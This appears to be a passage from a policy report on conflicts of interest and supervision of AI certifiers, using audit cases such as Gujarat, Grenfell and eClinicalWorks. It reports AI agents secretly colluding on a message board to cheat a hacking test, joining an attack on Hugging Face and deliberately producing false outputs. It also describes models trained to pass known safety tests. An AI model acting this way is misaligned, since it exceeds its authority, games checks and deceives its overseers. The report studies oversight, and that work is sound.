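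This model assumes a false pass is a deliberate choice, but it often won't be. An evaluator who likes the client's staff may stop looking for problems if the first week turns up none. Some psychologists think auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If they are right, penalties will prevent fewer false passes than the model predicts, because people who believe they are being honest don't consider what would happen if they were caught.

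### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives matter, and that a government can change them, comes from pollution audits in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state.

Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's emissions and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

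Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely read them.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for these audits. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

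- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

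Near the end, the engineers also made repeat visits to a sample of the plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for soot and other particles. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, while the engineers found 59%.

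The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the drop was not caused by better auditors signing up for the new scheme. Some false reporting remained, as auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of plants just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

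About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules polluted less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrank the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

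The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator punished extreme violations more often. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

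Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Testing each one separately would have required a much larger sample. The changes also depend on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, paying auditors from a pool would not have stopped plants from shopping for a lenient one. Without repeat checks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers.

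Two findings suggest that tying pay to accuracy and checking auditors' work each helped, but neither comes from random assignment, so other explanations are possible. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the trend, at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules soon after the engineers had checked one of their clients.

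Two years is also a short time, and auditors and the engineers who check them might eventually start to collude. Still, this evidence is much stronger than what most debates about audit reform draw on, because the study assigned plants to different rules at random.

### Credit ratings and factory audits

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of mortgage securities could shop among agencies for the rating they wanted, and many highly rated securities then collapsed.

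Moody's began charging companies for bond ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in the 1970s. Moody's gave higher ratings on average while only Moody's charged the companies. Once Standard & Poor's switched too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. Nobody assigned the payment rules at random, but a general change in the economy would not explain why Standard & Poor's ratings rose to match Moody's just when it changed who paid.

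Strobl and Xia, as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, later also compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Borrowers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by borrowers probably had more business at stake, as the model predicts, because a larger F makes leniency more rewarding.

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans, sliced up and sold to investors, that were at the centre of the financial crisis. A leading agency often gave its top rating to a larger slice than its main model supported, and the bundles with bigger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The agency had a quantitative model and overrode it. An AI certifier with sound tests could likewise pass a developer by deciding that a bad score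 was unrepresentative.

Supply-chain auditors visit factories to check working conditions, usually on behalf of the brands that buy from them. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when an auditor had visited that factory before, and when the team had less training or experience.

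The result on payment is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest. For example, some may have better conditions and want a certificate to prove it. The result on returning auditors is hard to apply to AI because an evaluator can need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Changing evaluators often would protect independence but lose much of that knowledge.

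Payment for other services can threaten a certifier's independence more than the audit fee. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. An AI certifier that also sold security advice or training data to developers would have a similar conflict of interest, even if officials assigned its audits.

### What carries over to AI

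AI certifiers face the same conflict of interest, and it is probably worse for them because there are so few frontier developers. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms, so an auditor who upset one plant could find many other clients. An AI evaluator that upsets one frontier developer may lose a fifth or a third of its possible clients.

The small number of certifiers partly offsets this. If only two firms can test for biological risk, a developer can't easily threaten to go elsewhere. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets have a stronger reason to protect their reputations, but add that even in very concentrated US markets, reporting has not stayed reliable without regulatory oversight. Governments would also be reluctant to put one of only two qualified firms out of business, which would lower the expected loss.

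Random assignment is harder with few verifiers. If only three were qualified, a developer would have a one in three chance of drawing the same one again, so a verifier would expect to assess each developer often. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, and these might suit AI better than annual ones. Officials could appoint a verifier for three years and then bar it from that developer for the next three, if there were enough verifiers.

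Of the measures used in Gujarat, repeat checks are the hardest to apply to AI. Two teams there could measure emissions from the same chimney with the same instrument, and the law set a limit for the plant. Two honest laboratories testing the same AI model can get quite different scores. If officials paid verifiers for agreeing with a second team, a verifier might copy the methods it expected that team to use, even if it knew better ones. Paying more to verifiers that do well in comparison tests on models with hidden abilities would be fairer.

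The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that punished the worst plants. If an AI evaluator's report goes only to the developer, or to officials who can't act on it, honest reporting may have much less effect.

### Evaluators who take no fee

The nonprofit METR has not accepted money from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations, along with a small technical contract with the European AI Office, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. This is stricter than its earlier practice. Barnes, who founded METR, said in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual employees, though not senior decision-makers, if these donations made up less than half of its funding. Barnes also acknowledged that METR was "not immune from conflicting incentives".

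The largest test of this policy so far came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and studied about 1,300 records of what agents had done and why. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

The findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, and there is no sign that the investigators softened them to please the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a hacking test, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 7% of the records contained false outputs that agents had deliberately produced, though the ones the investigators saw were crude tests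 of the method.

The investigators were limited in what they could examine. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended or whether the company's planned remedies were adequate. Nearly all the data came from one week, although agents had been using such message boards in training since May. The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

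OpenAI also gave the investigators free access to its models, and they used about $400,000 worth of it to analyse the records, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The analysis relied largely on a model that had played a minor part in the attack. In one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and the investigators had to correct its account.

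One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* praised the investigators but argued that the report was not truly independent, because OpenAI could redact it and because METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI's goodwill for free computing and an invitation to the next investigation. The second point is hard to dispute. OpenAI first planned for two days of work on its premises, and it could have declined to invite the team back the two times that it later did.

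Rif Saurous, a member of METR's technical staff, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted being careful because they wanted companies to let them back in, and she asked what they were avoiding saying.

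F therefore includes access to the developer's AI models as well as money. An evaluator that charges nothing still needs access to the next model for its research, and that access helps it attract donors and staff. Refusing fees removes the most obvious part of the conflict of interest, but the developer can still punish a harsh report by granting less access next time.

According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks for fair market pay. It refuses work whose pay depends on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps employees with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation.

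Apollo's approach is probably easier to expand, because each new client pays for the staff who do its work. METR's is safer where a wrong answer would do great harm, but donors are unlikely to pay for regular assessments of every frontier developer. Some evaluators may also end up depending on a few large donors instead of on developers, though donors have no obvious reason to want a dangerous model to pass unless they have invested in its developer.

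One simple safeguard is for evaluators to state what developers removed from their reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It says that, except where noted, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but a developer can't quietly remove the worst finding unless METR agrees to mislead them.

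### The payment rules now in law or proposed

Most of the American rules deal with the terms of payment and leave the choice of certifier to the developer.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses | Payment tied to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Law; no certifiers designated yet | The developer | Forbidden |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | The developer | Forbidden |
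| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | The developer | No ban for verifiers in the text |
| State assignment | Recommendation to California | Officials | Not settled |

A ban on tying payment to the result is useful, but it solves only the easy part of the problem. In the example above, the certifier gets no bonus for the false pass but does get the next four years of contracts, which the developer can award or withhold without putting any condition in writing.

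SB 813 also lets certifiers accept reasonable market rates. In Gujarat, the market rate was well below the cost of an honest audit because plants wanted only the auditor's signature. If AI developers can buy quick, lenient assessments, these will lower the market rate, and a careful certifier that charges twice as much could seem unreasonable. California's agency could prevent this by judging fees against the cost of the work instead of competitors' prices.

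The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers honest. A verifier with two or three clients would have fairly little to lose, so the threat would work only if detection were likely. Detection seems unlikely, at least without repeat assessments, because mistakes may take years to surface, as Scholl points out. The bill's right to prompt access would do more than a rule about fees to address the pressure Saurous described. A developer could still replace a verifier that criticized it, but could not deny the verifier access while it was engaged.

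California's experts want the state to consider assigning evaluations, which would remove the reward for pleasing a developer. The Gujarat results support assignment if the state also sets a fee high enough for thorough work and has someone check a sample of that work. The EU already uses a similar system for the few high-risk products that frontier developers build on their own models.

Support is growing for paying evaluators from a pool funded by companies and governments. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants such a pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, an industry-wide levy, and businesses that use AI in high-risk work, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence on which works best. Insurers would care about the probability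 of a catastrophe only if they had to cover enough of the damage.

The cost should not be an obstacle. Suppose a pool paid for two assessments a year of each of five very large developers, at $1 million each, and had another team repeat a fifth of them. That would cost $12 million a year. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, a very large developer spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so the levy would be less than a tenth of 1% of the developers' spending. Even if thorough assessments cost ten times as much, it would be less than 1%. The pool should also buy the computing power evaluators need, so that they don't depend on free credits from the company they are investigating.

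## Whether supervision of certifiers catches failures

The threat of losing its status gives a certifier reason to be careful only if its supervisor is likely to notice bad work. In three well-documented cases, involving breast implants, building materials and medical software, bad products got certificates and the certifiers' supervisors did not discover the problem. Studies of American financial auditors are more encouraging.

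### Breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants worldwide for almost two decades, until investigators discovered that it was passing off industrial silicone as a much more expensive medical product (Reuters, *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case*, 2018). TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system under EU medical device law. Although PIP's factory was in France, Germany had designated TÜV Rheinland and was responsible for monitoring it.

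TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*. It never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. TÜV Rheinland said its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

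A supervisor that checked TÜV Rheinland against the rules of the time might have found little wrong. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. The body did have to act on evidence that a device might not comply with the law.

France's highest court applied this ruling in 2018. According to Jones Day (2019), TÜV Rheinland's side had claimed that it checked PIP's raw material records. The court thought further investigation might have shown that PIP's purchases of approved gel did not match its sales. If a factory sells 10,000 implants that each contain 300 grams of gel, it needs three tonnes, so an auditor who finds receipts for one tonne should ask what went into the rest. An auditor could similarly compare the computing power an AI developer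 used with the training runs it declared.

A French court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court cleared it in 2015, which meant hundreds of women faced repaying damages, but the highest court overturned that decision in 2018. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) reports that the Paris court dismissed the claims of all women who had received their implants before September 2006. Other appeal courts reached very different decisions in 2021, and the highest court issued four more in May 2023, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* (2018) reports that the courts in the criminal case against PIP's executives recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud.

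Liability that is still in dispute 13 years after a company collapses is a poor substitute for supervision. It is also uneven because each EU country applies its own law on damages, as Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability* notes about the 2017 ruling.

The EU changed its rules for both certifiers and their supervisors. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits and advised notified bodies on how to conduct them, because there was no established practice. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required notified bodies to conduct these audits at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices during them. Five years is a long gap, but a manufacturer committing fraud has to keep it hidden throughout because it can't predict the audit date.

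Since 2013 the EU has also used joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states help a national authority examine a medical device certifier. An authority that is lenient with a local firm then has to defend its judgement to people with no stake in that firm. The EU's AI Act lets other governments object to a new notified body, but does not require their experts to take part in assessing the applicant.

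### The Grenfell Tower fire

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. It spread quickly mainly because the building's outer panels had a polyethylene core that fuelled it. The panels had a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier. UKAS had accredited the BBA since the early 2000s and assessed it against ISO/IEC 17065, the standard that supporters of accreditation would use to certify AI models.

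The findings on both organisations are in the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024). The manufacturer, Arconic, sold the panels to be either riveted flat or hung as folded "cassettes". The fire certificates it gave to the BBA covered only riveted panels. The BBA didn't ask for evidence on cassettes, and its 2008 certificate described how the panels would react to fire without distinguishing between the two. Grenfell Tower had cassettes. An AI certifier could make the same mistake if it tested a model with its filters on and let the developer use the certificate to sell a version without them.

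The BBA also certified a Kingspan insulation product, stating a fire rating for which no test data existed. For years it let Kingspan supply the wording on fire performance. The Inquiry accepted that dishonest manufacturers had deceived the BBA, but thought that robust procedures would have prevented this. It traced the problem to the BBA's need to attract the customers it was supposed to examine.

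UKAS had a policy of assessing each of the BBA's 13 product categories at least once every four years. Between 2008 and 2016 it assessed walls and cladding once, in 2009. When UKAS examined the BBA's work, it mostly checked whether staff had followed the steps in the BBA's contracts with manufacturers. The contract for Arconic's panels described one of these steps only as "behaviour under fire", so an assessor couldn't tell what the staff should have done.

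UKAS also relied on certifiers to report their own mistakes. In 2014 the BBA discovered that the Kingspan certificate contained a very serious misstatement about fire performance. It did not tell UKAS or record the error where UKAS would find it.

Supervision of the testing laboratory was no better. UKAS had accredited BRE, a former government agency, to run large-scale fire tests under ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard. UKAS planned to watch one of these tests every year from 2011 to 2016 but has a record of watching only one, in 2016. Meanwhile, a BRE manager advised Celotex, which made insulation used at Grenfell, on how to improve its system after a failed test. Celotex then passed with the help of extra fire-resistant boards that BRE's report did not mention.

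UKAS noticed some of BRE's weaknesses. From 2012 it repeatedly criticised the laboratory's internal audits and once threatened not to renew its accreditation. BRE improved for a while, then slipped back. UKAS accepted a fix for each fault without making BRE find out why the faults kept returning.

UKAS's assessment after the fire is even more troubling, because it then had good reason to look closely. When its assessors visited the BBA in July 2017, they knew that someone had made detailed allegations about the certificate for the panels. They required only two corrections, both of which the BBA had already identified. They reported that test data supported the certificate, and missed that the fire certificates covered only riveted panels. The lead assessor had worked for the BBA until 2012, which UKAS allowed because its policy required a gap of only two years.

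In October 2020 Kingspan told BRE that it had withdrawn several test reports because the tested material was not representative of what it sold. The trade press reported this shortly afterwards, but UKAS learned of it only in March 2021, when a staff member came across the article. UKAS sent an assessor, who wrote a critical report. After BRE objected, UKAS replaced the report with a milder version, then withdrew that too. The same assessor found numerous faults at BRE that summer.

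### What the British government plans to change

The Inquiry wanted a public regulator to certify construction products itself. The government accepted this only in principle. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026) would keep private certifiers but require every British one in the sector to hold a licence from the national construction products regulator. UKAS accreditation would count as evidence for a licence but would not be enough. The regulator could warn a certifier, restrict its work or ban it, and could assess a product itself if it had specific safety concerns.

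The regulator would also supervise UKAS, review its performance periodically and set up a board to monitor it. The ministry expects UKAS to carry out more unannounced and randomised inspections, and suggests that it publish anonymised audit findings. A builder could learn from these findings that a certifier had failed to check its evidence, but not which certifier. UKAS says it has learned from Grenfell and changed its assessments. The ministry wants more evidence that the changes have worked.

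The white paper proposes a system close to the hybrid that an AI safety institute could form with UKAS, except that its regulator would have legal power over both the certifiers and the accreditation body. Britain proposed this only after accreditation alone had failed, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone for frontier AI.

None of the licensing plan is in force as of December 2026. The consultation closed in May. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026) reported on 23 November that the government was still considering the responses, but the UK government's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* page lists a published outcome. Measures that need a new Act of Parliament must wait for a future session, according to Gowling WLG's *Construction Products Reform White Paper published*. A single construction regulator is not expected before 2028, 11 years after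 the Grenfell fire, according to Mondaq's *Government Responds To Single Construction Regulator Consultation*. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (2026) reports that the government had completed four of the 28 recommendations on the construction industry by February 2026.

### Medical software built to pass the test

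In 2009 the United States began a programme to pay doctors and hospitals that adopted certified electronic health records. To have its product certified, a software company had to declare that the product met the government's criteria and pass tests run by an accredited certifier that the health department had approved. The certifiers therefore had two layers of supervision, as they would under several proposals for AI.

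eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, allegedly got its certificate by cheating. Its software was supposed to retrieve any drug code from a complete database. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the certification test used only 16 codes, so the company typed those 16 directly into the program. The government also alleged that the software did not always check reliably for dangerous combinations of drugs.

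The certifier could have run this test correctly and still passed the product. A supervisor who read its files would have found no error in the procedure or the result, and one who repeated the test with the same 16 codes would have got the same result.

The case came to light because Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City agency, sued on the government's behalf under a law that rewards whistleblowers. In May 2017 eClinicalWorks, three founders and three other employees agreed to pay $155 million in total. Delaney received about $30 million. The settlement did not establish liability, and the company said it had addressed the issues, according to Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*. For the next five years the company had to pay an independent organisation to review its software quality controls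 and report to the health department's inspector general twice a year.

This is the closest precedent for AI certification because the developer knew the test and could change the product to suit it. Suppose a certifier tries 200 published attacks on a model that the developer has trained to refuse exactly those attacks. The model passes, and a criminal succeeds with a slightly different attack. With AI this can happen without any intent to cheat, since published test questions may end up in the training data. It would also be harder to prove, because no line of code in a model lists the questions it has memorised.

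Surprise questions would have caught eClinicalWorks easily. If the full database had 10,000 codes, software that included only 16 of them would have had a 0.16% chance of handling one chosen at random. AI certifiers also need fresh questions, but they would need many, because a model that has memorised a test may do fairly well on similar questions. The new questions also lose much of their value once the developer has seen them. A supervisor should therefore ask how often a certifier replaces its tests and who has seen them.

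The whistleblower's reward depended on public money. McDermott's *False Claims Act Settlement with eClinicalWorks Raises Questions* explains that the government alleged eClinicalWorks had caused its customers to make false claims for federal payments. If an AI certificate doesn't help anyone obtain public money, a technician who discovers a similar trick probably couldn't bring such a case.

### Evidence that inspections help

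These cases are well known because something went badly wrong. If UKAS had led a careless laboratory to improve in time, there would have been no public inquiry. Supervision could prevent nine failures out of ten and still look useless, because the public would see only the tenth. But some failures also stay hidden, as PIP's did for years. The cases can therefore show how supervision fails, but not how often it does.

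To measure the benefit of inspection, researchers need to compare auditors who face it with auditors who don't. American financial auditing makes this possible. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors review some of a firm's finished audits and judge whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinions.

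The PCAOB's inspections began to affect companies at different times, depending on who audited them and when their financial year ended. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used these differences to separate the effect of inspection from general changes in the market. They found that investors reacted more strongly to surprises in a company's reported earnings once the inspection regime applied to it. This suggests that investors trusted the accounts more, but it does not show that the accounts had become more accurate.

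Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied foreign companies listed in the United States. Some foreign governments had barred the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors. The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than those it could not. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, so inspection may not explain the whole gap.

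Inspectors' criticism also seems to change what auditors do. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) compared audit firms over time by how many faults inspectors had reported in their audits of clients' financial controls. After worse inspection results, auditors gave more clients an adverse opinion on those controls. The paper also found more adverse opinions for clients whose accounts contained misstatements, so the auditors were not just being harsher with everyone.

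Shroff (2015), in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, found that inspections of auditors outside the United States improved a standard measure of how reliable their clients' reported profits were, but found no evidence that this improvement changed how much the companies invested. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* concludes that most of the evidence favours inspections, but notes that the model has strong critics.

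These studies rely on indirect signs of audit quality, because researchers can't observe it directly. They also show only that audits improved, not that they were adequate. But because they compare inspected auditors with others, they are better evidence of the average effect of supervision than a few scandals are.

The PCAOB also has advantages that UKAS lacked. Accounting firms must accept PCAOB inspections to audit listed companies, whereas a certifier could decline UKAS accreditation. The PCAOB is funded mostly by a levy on listed companies and brokers, while UKAS depends on fees from the organisations it assesses. PCAOB inspectors apply detailed auditing standards, but inspectors of AI evaluators would not yet have comparable standards.

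### The powers a supervisor needs

A supervisor of AI certifiers would need five powers, none of which is enough alone.

| Power | How to use it on an AI certifier | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced visits | Arrive during an evaluation and compare the model, prompts and settings with the written plan | Problems in work that the certifier has already finished |
| Repeat tests | Run a random sample of evaluations again, with some new tasks | Dangers that neither test can detect |
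| Access to files | Read the model's raw answers, the failed runs and the drafts that the developer saw | Anything the certifier did not record |
| Public findings | Name the certifier and the fault, but leave out dangerous details | Faults that the supervisor has not found |
| Withdrawal of status | Suspend the certifier from one kind of work, then from all of it | Bad work by a certifier that nobody can replace |

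UKAS had the power to make unannounced visits but rarely used it. A licensing law should therefore set a minimum number of unannounced visits. It should also let the supervisor enter a developer's premises, where evaluators may do their most sensitive work.

Repeating a certifier's tests takes equipment and staff. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government says British regulators have to compete with private companies for scarce laboratory time, and it wants new public testing capacity partly for this reason. If a supervisor of AI certifiers lacked its own evaluators and computing power, it would have the same problem and would have to hire one certifier to check another. The two might be competitors or business partners.

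Access to files is useful only if the people reading them know what to look for. The BBA's file contained letters from 2007 in which Arconic negotiated the wording of its certificate. UKAS had the file in 2017 and did not question the letters. UKAS's technical committee on construction had not discussed fire safety since 2000. This is another reason for AI safety institutes to lend their experts to accreditation bodies.

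UKAS used to keep its reasons for suspending or withdrawing an accreditation confidential, but its terms now allow disclosure in cases of fraud or danger to people. The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, but withholds its criticisms of a firm's quality controls for 12 months and never publishes them if the firm fixes the problem in that time. The PCAOB's approach would suit the supervision of AI certifiers, because it would give them a reason to fix problems quickly and warn the public about those that don't.

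The power to withdraw accreditation is the hardest to use. After the fire, UKAS does not appear to have considered suspending the BBA. BRE would have been even harder to suspend, because for many years it was the only organisation in Britain that could run the large-scale fire test. A supervisor of AI evaluators would face the same difficulty if only two or three firms were qualified. A public laboratory that could take over a suspended firm's work would make the threat of suspension more credible.
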